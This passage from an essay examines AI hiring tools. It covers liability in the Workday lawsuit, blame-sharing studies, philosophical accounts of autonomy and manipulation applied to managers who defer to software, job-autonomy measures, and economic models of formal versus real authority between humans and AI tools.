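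More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. In the filings, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" and says that recruiters and managers at each employer choose whom to reject. It adds that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and hasn't decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

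Workday's argument depends on the manager's right to disagree, because if managers make the decision, the vendor has only supplied information. The argument is weaker for any applicants whom managers never saw because a shortlist left them out. The suit isn't against individual managers, so none of them would owe damages if Workday won. But lawyers trying to establish who decided could well ask managers what they looked at and for how long.

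### The moral crumple zone

A manager in this position might become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure although she had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, blaming the person protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, but a light on their control panel had misled them. It showed that the system had sent a valve the signal to close, and they took it to mean that the valve had closed.

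Elish's cases show that people close to a failure sometimes take too much of the blame, but they can't show how often. A manager who approves a shortlist could be in the same position if her company later holds her responsible for everyone the software left out. She could not fairly use this as an excuse if she had the whole file, enough time and clear evidence against the software's answer, and still clicked "accept".

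In a related study, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault for harms involving generative AI, such as the loss of a company's data, among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that provided it. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

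Three participants started with the same division: 10% to the victim, 40% to the provider, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They reassigned the AI's share in different ways:

| Participant | Victim | Provider | User |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the whole 15% to the provider | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Scaled up everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved fault away from the provider | 25% | 30% | 45% |

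Nguyen and colleagues found that in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or user took on fault that the provider could have absorbed. That figure includes answers that increased everyone's share in proportion, which is natural when one party drops out. Counting only shifts beyond that, the figure was 27%, and the user was among those who gained fault in 16 of 95 answers. So a user who hopes that people will blame the machine may still receive some of that blame, though usually not a disproportionate amount. The users in these stories weren't professionals acting on a recommendation, so the figures may not apply to doctors or managers.

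### Dividing liability between the user and the maker

Lawmakers could reduce users' liability by making the tool's maker pay part of the damages, but this changes how careful each of them is. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model a maker who chooses a tool's accuracy and price, and a user who buys it, sees its prediction and decides how much effort to put into her own judgement. If a risky decision harms a third party, the law divides the damages between user and maker.

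Suppose the tool gives a favourable prediction that has a 20% chance of being wrong, in which case going ahead causes $10,000 of damage. A careful check has an even chance of turning up a reason to hold back. The check therefore prevents 0.2 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $1,000 of damage on average. What it is worth to the user depends on her share of the bill and on how accurate she thinks the tool is:

| User's belief about the prediction | She pays all the damage | She pays half |
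| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% chance of error (correct) | $1,000 | $500 |
| 10% chance of error (overconfident in the tool) | $500 | $250 |

If the check costs $600 in time, it is worth doing, but only the user who knows the true error rate and pays for all the damage will do it. A user is less careful when others pay for part of the damage.

Obidzinski and Oytana show that if users judge the tool correctly, making them bear all the damage from errors gives the best result. They will then pay more for a tool that makes fewer errors, which gives the maker the right incentive to improve it. Overconfident users undervalue such improvements. Suppose the maker could cut the error rate by 5 points, which would save $500 per favourable prediction, but users would notice an improvement of only 2 points. If users bear all the damage, they will pay only $200 more for the better tool. If the maker bears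 half, it saves $250 in damages and can charge $100 more, so it gains $350, which is closer to the $500 the improvement is worth.

Sharing liability can therefore improve the tool while making its user less careful. The example also leaves out that users check less when a tool gets better, so a maker who pays for part of their mistakes may hold back on accuracy. If users overestimate how much each improvement helps, the maker invests too much in accuracy, and sharing liability reduces the excess. The less accurate tool then makes users more careful, which can outweigh the effect of their smaller share of liability. In the model, sharing is better than full user liability only under certain conditions. The model also assumes a maker without competitors and a user who never takes the risky option after an unfavourable prediction, so it doesn't cover users who override a "reject".

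In the model, the user both does the checking and pays the damages. In a company, the manager does the checking and the employer usually pays. An employer that faces larger damages might give the manager more time to read the files. It might also order her to follow the software if its lawyers think an override would look worse in court.

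## Personal autonomy: what philosophical accounts say about steered choices

A court may hold a manager responsible for a choice that her software strongly influenced. Whether the choice was her own is a separate question, which philosophers discuss under the heading of personal autonomy, or self-government.

Outside causes affect everything people do, so influence alone can't destroy autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes the task as distinguishing influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a role in it. Philosophers agree that brainwashing undermines autonomy but disagree about why. The encyclopedia's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that freedom concerns whether people can act on their desires, while autonomy concerns whether those desires are really theirs. Someone can also be autonomous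 in general but lack autonomy in one matter, as some smokers do about smoking. Similarly, a manager who loses autonomy over one shortlist may still be autonomous in the rest of her life.

Suppose three managers use the same hiring software, and each has one interview left to offer. The software ranks Omar first and Lena sixth, and all three managers invite Omar.

The checking manager compared several years of the software's predictions with how long people stayed and found them more accurate than her own. She decided to follow the software unless she has information it lacks. The unaware manager reads both files and believes she chose Omar on merit. But she read his file first and measured Lena against it, and she would have invited Lena if Lena's file had come first. The fearful manager thinks Lena is the better applicant, but invites Omar because the log records every override and she doesn't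 want to explain a bad hire to her superiors.

### Endorsing one's own motives

In Harry Frankfurt's account, first published in 1971, people have desires to do things and also desires about which of those desires should move them. His test is whether a person, on reflection, wants to be moved by the motive that moves her. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. When he acts on it anyway, Frankfurt writes in a passage on a Pomona College page, he can say that what moves him is "a force other than his own". An addict who is content with his craving passes the test, even if he couldn't have resisted it.

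The main objection is that this leads to a regress. If a motive becomes mine because I approve of it, something must also make the approval mine, and a further approval would raise the same question. Frankfurt replies that wholehearted commitment leaves nothing further to settle. But a hypnotist who could implant a desire could presumably implant wholehearted approval of it too. Gerald Dworkin's early version of the account excludes such cases by requiring that the process by which people come to identify with their desires not be alien to them, but this leaves open which influences count as alien.

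### How the motive arose

Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, tries to settle this by looking at the desire's history. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she meets four conditions:

1. She was in a position to reflect on how the desire developed.
2. She didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it.
3. Her lack of resistance wasn't due to something that inhibits reflection, such as drugs or emotional stress, unless she chose to expose herself to it while free of such influences.
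4. Her reflection and the resulting desires are minimally rational.

This avoids the regress because the third condition only requires certain factors to be absent. It doesn't require another act of approval.

Paul Benson objects with the case of an eighteen-year-old student who does well and has many friends but spends a lot of time and money on her looks. The fashion industry has taught her to tie her worth to her appearance. If she looked back on how she learned this, she might see nothing wrong with it, because she would be judging by the standard she was taught. Christman later reformulated the test to ask whether she would feel alienated from the desire, either in judgement or in emotion. Her desire would then fail the test if she felt uneasy about her beauty routine, even if she couldn't say why, but it would still pass if she felt no unease. Many defenders of such accounts accept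 this because they would rather count some doubtful desires as autonomous than let a theorist overrule people's considered values.

### Responding to reasons

Susan Wolf describes a boy called JoJo, whose father, a sadistic tyrant, raises him to share his values. JoJo wholeheartedly endorses his own cruelty. Wolf argues that he isn't free because his upbringing has destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong. On accounts of this kind, people govern themselves only if their motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what they do. *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* favours a capacity like this over endorsement, arguing in part that endorsement can't adequately explain responsibility. A milder version requires only that people can reason from their own beliefs and desires and adjust their motives to fit their conclusions, even if some of those beliefs are false.

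The objection is that people who govern themselves badly still govern themselves. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has betrayed him. He misses many reasons to doubt it, but the killing is surely his own act. One reply is that Othello wants to do only what he has good reason to do, and that he hasn't authorised the killing because he doesn't know what he is really doing. This reply is more convincing when someone else has deceived the person, as Iago deceived Othello, than when the person's own vanity or temper is to blame.

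### Adequate options and independence

Joseph Raz, whose account of authority is part of the debate about deference, adds conditions for autonomy that lie outside the mind. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. He imagines two people who lack adequate options. A man trapped in a pit has enough food but can choose only such things as when to eat and when to sleep, so nothing he chooses matters much. A wild animal hunts a woman on a desert island day and night, so she can think only about staying alive.

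In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall uses the man in the pit to argue that psychological tests of autonomy aren't enough, since the man's mind may be working perfectly well. Wall also describes someone who weighs several options and picks the one she likes best, then learns that it was the only one open to her. She got what she wanted but had no control over whether she got it. A manager who chooses the best person on a shortlist might feel the same if she discovered that the software had already removed every serious rival.

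Critics ask how many options are adequate. Wall points out that adding more doesn't always help, because some options tempt people away from plans they care about. He suggests judging a set of options by how well it serves the chooser's outlook and by what the options are really worth. This test has no precise threshold, but it can still settle clear cases. By that standard, a manager needs a list with several serious contenders, not forty files. Another dispute concerns Raz's claim that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good, which *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues is too strong.

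### Standing among other people

Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) collects accounts in which autonomy depends on social relationships. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* distinguishes causal versions, in which relationships help or hinder the abilities a person needs to be autonomous, from constitutive versions, in which a person's social position is part of what makes her autonomous.

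Thomas Hill's "Deferential Wife" wears the clothes her husband prefers, moves to the city that suits his career, and counts her own interests as less important than his. She seems entirely content, so she may well pass Frankfurt's test. Marina Oshana says that she lacks autonomy anyway, "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". For Oshana, autonomous people must have practical power over the important matters in their lives. Political philosophers make a related point about domination, which means living under someone's unchecked power even if they never use it. Andrea Westlund looks instead at whether a person is prepared to answer for her commitments when others challenge them, so two women who accept the same subordinate role may differ in autonomy.

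Critics think it disrespectful to tell a competent woman who endorses her way of life that she isn't autonomous, and they worry that it invites others to interfere. Christman adds that Oshana has built an egalitarian ideal into a concept meant to describe self-rule. Defenders reply that a person can lack power without lacking judgement, so calling her non-autonomous doesn't imply that she is incompetent or that others should decide for her. Mackenzie partly reconciles the two sides by separating three dimensions of autonomy: the opportunity to make important decisions, the skills to make them, and a sense of being entitled to make them. The Deferential Wife may have the skills but lack the opportunity and the sense of entitlement.

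### Where the accounts disagree about the three managers

| Account | Checking manager | Unaware manager | Fearful manager |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsement | Her own choice | Her own choice, if only conscious motives count | Her own choice, if she accepts being moved by fear |
| History of the motive | Her own choice | Not her own, if she would have objected to the effect of the order | Her own choice, unless stress clouded her reflection |
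| Response to reasons | Her own choice, if she stays alert to exceptions | Partly her own | Her own choice, if threats count as reasons |
| Options and independence | Her own choice, if the list was adequate | Not independent, if the order manipulated her | Not independent, if the penalty amounts to coercion |
| Social standing | Depends on her power at work | Depends on her power at work | Not her own, if her superiors can punish her at will |

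The checking manager does well on nearly every account, although she gives up her own judgement on Omar and Lena. She has judged that she should follow the software, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy treats judging that one should take someone else's advice as an exercise of one's own authority. But she needs to keep that judgement up to date. If the vendor retrains the software next year and she keeps following it without checking it again, she is relying on a different tool's record.

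She might also have come to distrust her own judgement in a less healthy way. Benson describes a doctor who treats his excitable wife as mentally unstable until she loses confidence in her own mind. She believes him because she trusts him and the science he cites. A superior who met every disagreement with "the software knows better" could do something similar to a manager. Carolyn McLeod's account helps to distinguish the two situations, because McLeod thinks autonomy requires justified self-trust. A manager who has learned from good evidence that she forecasts badly doesn't lose autonomy by trusting her forecasts less.

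The accounts disagree most about the unaware manager. Her motive was to find the best applicant, and she endorses it. The position of Omar's file was a cause of her choice but not a motive, so she had nothing to endorse or reject. Christman's test can handle this case if we apply it to her preference for Omar, which developed partly because she read his file first, and ask whether she would have resisted that development had she known the file's position was influencing her.

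Her answer may depend on how we describe what happened. She might not mind if she is told only that Omar and Lena were about equally good and that the order broke the tie, but she might be appalled to learn that the same software breaks nearly every tie in favour of White applicants. Christman allows any description of the process that she can consider, as long as it doesn't plainly conflict with what is true at a deeper level. "The order was arbitrary" would fail that requirement if the order followed race.

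How far the unaware manager responds to reasons is a matter of degree. Suppose she mentally scores applicants out of 100 and, without noticing, adds five points to whichever file she reads first. If she reads Omar's file first, Lena gets the interview when she is eight points better than him, but not when she is three points better. The manager responds to large differences but not to small ones. Philosophers who require a "wide enough" range of reasons haven't said whether a gap of five points is too much, though it may decide the choice between two strong applicants.

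### A free choice under bad incentives

The fearful manager knows why she is inviting Omar. Aristotle gives the example of a captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would want to do that in good weather, but the captain chooses it for a good reason. The manager may likewise have sensibly decided that her job matters more to her than one interview. A company, unlike a storm, could have behaved differently, so she may have a complaint against it even if her choice was free.

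One way to tell a free choice under bad incentives from a loss of control over one's judgement is to ask what would change the decision. If the company stopped penalising failed overrides, the fearful manager would invite Lena the next day. That change would not affect the unaware manager, who would need to see the files in a different order. In *Human Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Carina Prunkl distinguishes two ways AI systems can affect autonomy. They can affect authenticity, or whether people's beliefs and motives are their own, which is the problem for the unaware manager. They can also affect agency, or people's ability to act on those beliefs and motives, which is the problem for the fearful one.

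Fear sometimes removes autonomy. Brixel counts both coercion by other people and duress from circumstances as threats to autonomy, because both force a person to act instead of doing what she wants. The prospect of losing a small part of a bonus hardly forces anyone, but a manager who supports a family and expects to be fired is much closer to being forced, even if she deliberates calmly. The accounts based on reasons don't settle when fear removes autonomy, since philosophers disagree about whether a credible threat is among the reasons an autonomous person responds to.

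Oshana's account draws attention to superiors' power to penalise, whether or not they use it. Suppose one manager's superiors are not allowed to penalise an override that she has explained in writing, while another's have never penalised one but could at any time. The two managers might override equally often, but only the first has a right to do so that doesn't depend on her superiors' goodwill.

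If a manager complies for years because she fears a penalty, her compliance may turn into deference, and the fear can then become a problem of authenticity too. Removing the penalty wouldn't immediately restore her habit of forming her own opinions.

### The argument that steering wrongs the user

None of the three managers has lost an option, since each could have invited Lena. Some critics of defaults, frames and rankings think that designers can wrong people even so:

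1. Defaults, frames and rankings influence choices by bypassing deliberation.
2. Influence that bypasses deliberation is manipulation.
3. Manipulation violates the autonomy of the person it influences.
4. So designers who use defaults, frames and rankings to influence people wrong them.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of a nudge, reject the conclusion for the cases they defend. In *Nudge* (2008), they favour nudges that make people better off by their own standards and are easy and cheap to avoid. A pre-selected "reject" that takes twenty minutes of paperwork to change isn't easy to avoid. Sunstein has since discussed "sludge", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) defines as deliberately making an action harder than necessary so that people won't take it. If the company added the paperwork to discourage overrides, it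 is better described as sludge.

The first premise is true of only some cases. A manager who keeps a default because she assumes that head office had a reason for it has deliberated, if only briefly. So has one who opens the top file first because the software usually predicts well. The premise fits better when a manager prefers "80% will stay" to "20% will leave" without seeing that they mean the same thing, or when she measures everyone against the first strong file. Even then, "bypassing" is too strong if it means that she didn't deliberate at all, because she may have thought for an hour about Omar and Lena without noticing the influence.

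Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch defend a more careful version in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010). They don't object to designers who inform people or try to persuade them with reasons. But they think a designer who exploits a flaw in how people decide takes some of their control over their own evaluations, even if all the options remain. On this view, showing a manager a risk score respects her, but using a misleading frame does not, however good the effects. Many real displays both inform people and exploit such flaws. A ranked list, for example, shows a manager what the software predicts but also makes her more likely to favour whoever she reads about first.

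### When influence becomes manipulation

Many kinds of influence seem innocent even though they aren't rational persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation gives the example of dressing up for a job interview. A good suit on one day is little evidence of how an applicant usually dresses or works, yet few people would call wearing it manipulative. Nagging and guilt trips are manipulative, even though their targets readily notice them. Bypassing deliberation is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, at least as people ordinarily use the word.

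Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) propose that manipulation is hidden influence, which people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits much of what software does, although nagging is a problem for it too. A manager using a ranking can see the list and knows that someone ordered it, but she may not see how the order affects her judgement. Some of the recruiters whom Fabris and colleagues observed said that rank wouldn't affect them. A ranking is never hidden if only the list has to be visible, but almost every ranking is hidden from some of its users if its effect must be visible too.

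In *Salvaging the Concept of Nudge* (2013), Yashar Saghai proposes a test that depends less on what users happen to notice than on whether they could easily resist an influence. To remain in control, a person must be able to notice the pressure and stop herself from giving in, and her circumstances mustn't make either hard. A manager with ten files, a free afternoon and some training on how display order affects choices might meet these conditions, but might not if she had forty files and half an hour, even using the same software. If Saghai is right, a vendor can't certify that its display is harmless, because that depends partly on the manager's workload.

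According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, many counterexamples have crippled the accounts that define manipulation as hidden influence, bypassed reason or subverted autonomy. A rival account treats manipulation as trickery, in which someone induces another person to hold a false belief, feel an unsuitable emotion or attend to the wrong thing. The hotel software that seems to have exaggerated its recommended price changes is a clearer case of this than any default. The same exaggerated recommendation could trick a new manager who took it at face value into a false belief, but not an experienced one who allowed for the exaggeration.

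Software also raises the question of who the manipulator is. A vendor's program might test hundreds of screen layouts and keep whichever one makes managers accept the most recommendations. Nobody would have planned that layout, and the program has no human-like intentions. Some philosophers say that technology can manipulate in a looser sense, or that its influence is merely "manipulation-like". In Michael Klenk's view, people manipulate when they use a method of influence without caring whether it reveals good reasons to the person they are influencing. A vendor that selects layouts only by acceptance rate fits this description, because it would keep a layout that made managers accept bad advice. A vendor that selected layouts by how often managers accepted good advice and rejected bad advice would not fit it.

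### Whether manipulation violates autonomy

The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. She argues that a manipulator typically relies on the target to make a choice, and so doesn't take the choice away. She also argues that an autonomous person wouldn't refuse all manipulation, because people value some relationships that involve a good deal of it, such as romantic love. Her opponents reply that a false belief can reduce people's autonomy by stopping them from reaching goals they have chosen for themselves, even if they are still able to choose. The unaware manager, who wants to interview the best applicant but passes over someone slightly better, has suffered this kind of loss.

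Steering can also bring people closer to what they want, as when a default leads a manager to interview the internal applicants she had long meant to see. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty, which is roughly having the say over one's own affairs, from autonomy as non-alienation, which is living in line with one's deeper commitments. The default makes the manager less alienated from her commitments, but it does not increase her sovereignty if the company set it without asking her. She could gain both kinds of autonomy by choosing the default herself.

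Encyclopedias and textbooks discuss a similar case in private life. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner, and a friend manipulates her so that she doesn't go back. Many people think the friend acts rightly, but that an honest way of helping would have been better if there had been one. A designer with a good default can usually help honestly, because telling the manager about the default takes one sentence.

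### The reply that some default is unavoidable

Thaler and Sunstein often answer their critics by pointing out that designers can't avoid influencing people. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and a list of applicants has to start with somebody. Since every arrangement favours something, they argue, designers may as well choose one that does good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry responds with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a crowded underground train and can't help bumping into people. When he notices a rival for the job near the door, he deliberately bumps him onto the platform just as the doors close. Jones was bound to bump into somebody, but that doesn't excuse bumping his rival off the train. Hausman and Welch similarly hold that accidental influences on people's choices don't justify deliberately shaping those choices.

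The example of Jones shows that inevitability isn't a justification, but not that every deliberate arrangement is wrong. His push would be wrong because of what he was trying to do. Listing applicants alphabetically would favour people called Abbott for no reason. An order based on accurate predictions also favours whoever comes first, but it gives the manager useful information. Selling the top places, as in the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, is more like Jones's push if employers don't know about the sale.

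The reply also applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. A list has to have some order, but a form often doesn't need a default, because it can stay blank until the manager picks an option. A company can also print both "80% will stay" and "20% will leave" instead of choosing one. One of them must still come first, but that is a smaller influence than leaving the other out. The company can also show different managers the same applicants in different orders, so that no applicant always benefits from the top place.

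When designers can't avoid influencing a choice, Thaler and Sunstein use a test borrowed from John Rawls, which asks whether the designers would be willing to defend the influence in public. A company could tell its managers that it lists applicants by their predicted chance of staying. It would find it much harder to tell them that it had added paperwork to the "interview" option to make them give up on interviewing. The test is incomplete because a company might willingly defend a default in general terms without knowing how strongly it affects people.

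Thaler and Sunstein's other defence, that nudges leave people better off by their own standards, applies poorly to decisions people make for their employer. A default pension contribution benefits the employee who keeps it, but a default of "reject" mainly serves the company and disadvantages the applicant, who is not the person being nudged. The company must instead justify the default by its legitimate interest in how the manager makes decisions on its behalf.

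### Consent to an employer's methods

A company might say that its managers agreed to all this when they took the job, and consent can matter. Christman's third condition allows for influences that impair reflection, provided that people chose to expose themselves to them while thinking clearly. For example, a manager who knows that she favours talkative applicants might ask for a display that hides the interview notes until she has read the files, which limits her later choices for her own reasons.

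Ordinary consent at work is usually weak. Enoch writes that the force of consent depends on background conditions, and that people usually give it from a heavily restricted set of options. If a manager needs the salary and would find similar software at every other employer, signing her contract is only weak evidence that she accepts each of the company's methods. Her consent still has some value, because nobody deceived her about the job.

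Consent also covers only what a person knows about. A manager who agrees to a clause reading "managers will use decision-support software" does not learn from it about exaggerated forecasts or how much being listed first helps an applicant. If the company explains these things, the influence is no longer hidden, which removes one objection, but the influence itself may remain. A manager who has read that the order of a list affects judgement can still measure every applicant against the first.

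Even informed consent may not make later decisions autonomous. Wall distinguishes choosing a life autonomously from continuing to live autonomously. John Stuart Mill, for instance, thought that Mormon women entered polygamous marriages freely but that the marriages then left them unfree. A manager could choose, with full information, a job in which she accepts whatever the software recommends. The decisions she made in that job would hardly be her own, even though she chose the job herself. This is not wrong if everyone understands the arrangement, and a person with a rich life outside work may not mind it.

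Whether a company may steer a manager's choices depends partly on whether it tells her that the decisions are hers. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship, and those terms differ between friends, sellers and employers. An employer may openly order a manager to follow a tool's ranking. She can then object, comply or resign, and if the ranking proves bad, she can point to the order. If the employer instead steers her towards the same choices and records them as her own judgement, it gets her obedience without giving an order, and she has to answer for the result.

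## Autonomy at work: discretion, authority and control

Researchers who study organisations have mostly looked at how much a role lets its holder decide, and have seldom asked whether her motives are her own. By that standard, an open instruction to follow a ranking reduces a manager's autonomy because it leaves her less to decide. A manager who can pick as she likes from forty applicants still has plenty of autonomy, even if the order of the list shaped her preference without her knowing and led her to the same choices.

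### Measuring job autonomy

The psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham developed the best-known account of job autonomy in the 1970s. They define it as the degree to which a job gives its holder freedom, independence and discretion in scheduling the work and choosing how to do it. It is one of five characteristics that employees rate from 1 to 7. The others are skill variety (the range of abilities the job uses), task identity (whether the employee completes a whole piece of work), task significance (how much the work matters to other people) and feedback (how clearly the work shows her how well she is doing). Hackman and Oldham combine the five into one number:

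motivating potential score = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

Hackman and Oldham's motivating potential score averages skill variety, task identity and task significance because each can make work feel meaningful, so a job low in one can make up for it with another. The score multiplies this average by autonomy and feedback because Hackman and Oldham thought employees must also feel responsible for the results of their work, which takes autonomy, and know what those results are, which takes feedback.

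Suppose the hiring manager rates her job 5 for variety, 6 for identity, 7 for significance, 6 for autonomy and 4 for feedback. The first three ratings average 6, so her score is 6 × 6 × 4 = 144. Her company then installs the software, and she lowers her autonomy rating to 3, which halves the score to 72. If the software also shows her how long her past hires stayed, she might raise feedback to 6, which brings the score to 108. Feedback alone could not bring it back to 144, because that would take a rating of 8 and the scale stops at 7.

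The halving depends on multiplying the ratings, which later research didn't support. Fried and Ferris reviewed the evidence in 1987 and found that adding the ratings predicted outcomes such as job satisfaction at least as well. If we add the manager's five ratings, the total falls only from 28 to 25, and better feedback brings it back to 27.

Multiplying also makes the results depend on how the questionnaire numbers its answers. Two jobs might both average 5 for variety, identity and significance. If the first has 2 for autonomy and 7 for feedback, it scores 5 × 2 × 7 = 70. If the second has 3 and 4.5, it scores 5 × 3 × 4.5 = 67.5. But if the same answers were numbered from 0 to 6, the first job would score 4 × 1 × 6 = 24 and the second would score higher, at 4 × 2 × 3.5 = 28. The manager's loss of autonomy is probably bad for her motivation, but "half" isn't a meaningful measure of how bad.

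A single autonomy rating can also hide which kind of autonomy the manager has lost. In 1985 James Breaugh divided job autonomy into autonomy over method, schedule and criteria, the last being a say in the standards used to judge one's work. The hiring software might leave the manager free to interview however and whenever she likes, while her company judges her only by how many hires stay for a year. She then cannot act on her view that someone who does excellent work for nine months is worth more than someone who does dull work for two years. In Breaugh's terms, she has autonomy over method and schedule but not over criteria.

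### Depending on a tool willingly

Self-determination theory, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, comes closer to the philosophers' question. It treats autonomy as a psychological need, which people meet when they act willingly because they enjoy what they are doing or see the point of it. The theory distinguishes autonomy from independence, which means not relying on others. A manager who gladly follows hiring software's advice after checking its record is autonomous, even though she depends on the software. If her boss instead leaves her to choose from forty applicants' files without help, and threatens to fire her if the new hire leaves, she is independent but may feel controlled.

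The theory arranges people's reasons for doing a task from the most controlled to the most autonomous. At the controlled end, people act for a reward or to avoid a punishment, like the manager who follows the software because she fears having to explain an override. Next, they act to avoid guilt or shame. Further along, they accept the purpose of the task, even if they don't enjoy it, and may come to see it as part of their wider values. At the autonomous end, they do the task for its own sake.

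An employer can move people along this range without giving them more to decide. In 1994 Deci and colleagues gave students a dull computer task and varied whether they received a reason for doing it, an acknowledgement that it was boring, and instructions that stressed choice over pressure. The more of these students received, the more likely they were to continue the task when they were free to stop. A company with good grounds for a cutoff might similarly make it easier to accept by explaining it. But the experiment was short and the task harmless, and a persuasive explanation could also lead managers to accept a bad cutoff. Because the theory relies on how willing people feel, it has trouble, as Frankfurt's account does, with someone who is content because she doesn't know what is influencing her.

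### Why employees accept direction at all

Most employees follow most instructions without weighing them. In *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), Chester Barnard, who ran a telephone company, explained that each employee has a range of orders she will carry out without asking whether they are right, which he called a zone of indifference. Its width depends on how the benefits of the job compare with its burdens. For most hiring managers, an order to use new screening software falls inside the zone, while an order to reject everyone over fifty should fall well outside it.

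Herbert Simon took up the idea in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) under the name "area of acceptance". For Simon, a subordinate accepts authority when she lets someone else's decision guide her without examining its merits herself. Deference to a tool is nearly the same, but a manager usually defers to software because she thinks it is accurate, and to her boss because that is part of the job. If her boss orders her to follow the software, she can do so without having an opinion about its accuracy.

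Simon later explained why both sides would want such an arrangement. Suppose a manager finds two tasks about equally pleasant, and which one is worth $100 more to the company changes from day to day. A contract that fixed her task in advance would often give the company the less valuable one. If the company can choose each morning instead, it gains and she gives up almost nothing, so she will agree for a small rise in pay. The same reasoning suggests that managers will mind software least when its choice makes little difference to them. A manager would object less to software choosing between two similar temps than to it choosing a deputy she will work beside for years.

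Barnard also thought that people accept an order only if they understand it and believe that it fits the organisation's purpose and their own interests. Software can change what a manager does without giving her an order to judge. If the vendor raises the cutoff from 50 to 60, more applicants appear on her screen with "reject" already selected, but she has had no occasion to decide whether the change falls within her zone of indifference.

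Hambrick and Finkelstein introduced managerial discretion in 1987 to explain why some chief executives make a large difference to their companies and others hardly any. Discretion is a manager's latitude of action, and it depends on the industry, the company and the manager herself. An action lies within her discretion if she is aware of it and if it falls within the zone of acceptance of the people with power over her, meaning the range of actions they wouldn't find unacceptable.

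This fits the hiring manager well, though she is not a chief executive. If her superiors can't tolerate a failed override, hiring someone marked "reject" is outside her discretion even though the rules allow it. If the software hides the applicant in 25th place, inviting him is also outside her discretion, because she doesn't know he exists. Training her to be braver would help with the first problem but not the second.

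### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models the difference between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (effective control). In the model, a boss with formal authority learns which project is best with probability E, and a subordinate learns it with probability e. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes the one he prefers, and she approves it because a blind choice would be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e, even though he never has formal authority.

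Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, replace the boss's own search with an AI and ask whether the AI or the employee should have the last word. Here E is the chance that the tool finds the options' values, and e is the chance that the manager does, which rises with her effort. The company gains B from its favourite option and αB from the manager's favourite, where α is between 0 and 1. The manager gains b from her own favourite and βb from the company's, which is the one the tool recommends. If she has the last word, the expected payoffs are:

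company: e × αB + (1 − e) × E × B

manager: e × b + (1 − e) × E × βb − cost of effort

She chooses her own favourite whenever she has found it, and otherwise takes the tool's recommendation if there is one. If the tool has the last word, she gets to choose only when it finds nothing:

company: E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB

manager: E × βb + (1 − E) × e × b − cost of effort

The user's effort depends on whether she or the tool makes the final decision. If she decides, finding out for herself helps even when the tool has an answer, because she can substitute an option she likes better. If the tool decides, her work is wasted whenever the tool succeeds. With the simple effort cost that Athey and colleagues use as an illustration (e²/2, with b set to 1), her optimal effort is 1 − βE if she decides and 1 − E if the tool does.

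Suppose that B is 1, α is 0.9 and β is 0.5. A weak tool finds the answer 40% of the time and a strong one 80%:

| Tool | Who has the last word | Manager's choice stands | Tool's choice stands | Neither finds an answer | Company's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Manager | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Weak | Manager | 80% | 8% | 12% | 0.80 |
| Strong | Manager | 60% | 32% | 8% | 0.86 |
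| Weak | Tool | 36% | 40% | 24% | 0.72 |
| Strong | Tool | 4% | 80% | 16% | 0.84 |

A manager who can overrule the strong tool is less well informed than the tool (60% against 80%), but she keeps real authority over 60% of decisions. In another 32%, her authority is only formal because she has nothing to weigh against the tool's recommendation. If the company removes her power to overrule it, she almost stops looking for information, and her real authority falls to 4%.

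The table also shows the company doing worse with either tool than with none, because the manager relies on the tool and searches less. This result depends on the example's extreme assumption that she would always find the answer alone, and in reality many tools are worth having. But the model shows how a better tool can make decisions worse, and Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found a similar effect in an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Those who worked with a more accurate AI spent less time on the résumés and judged them less accurately than those who worked with a poorer one.

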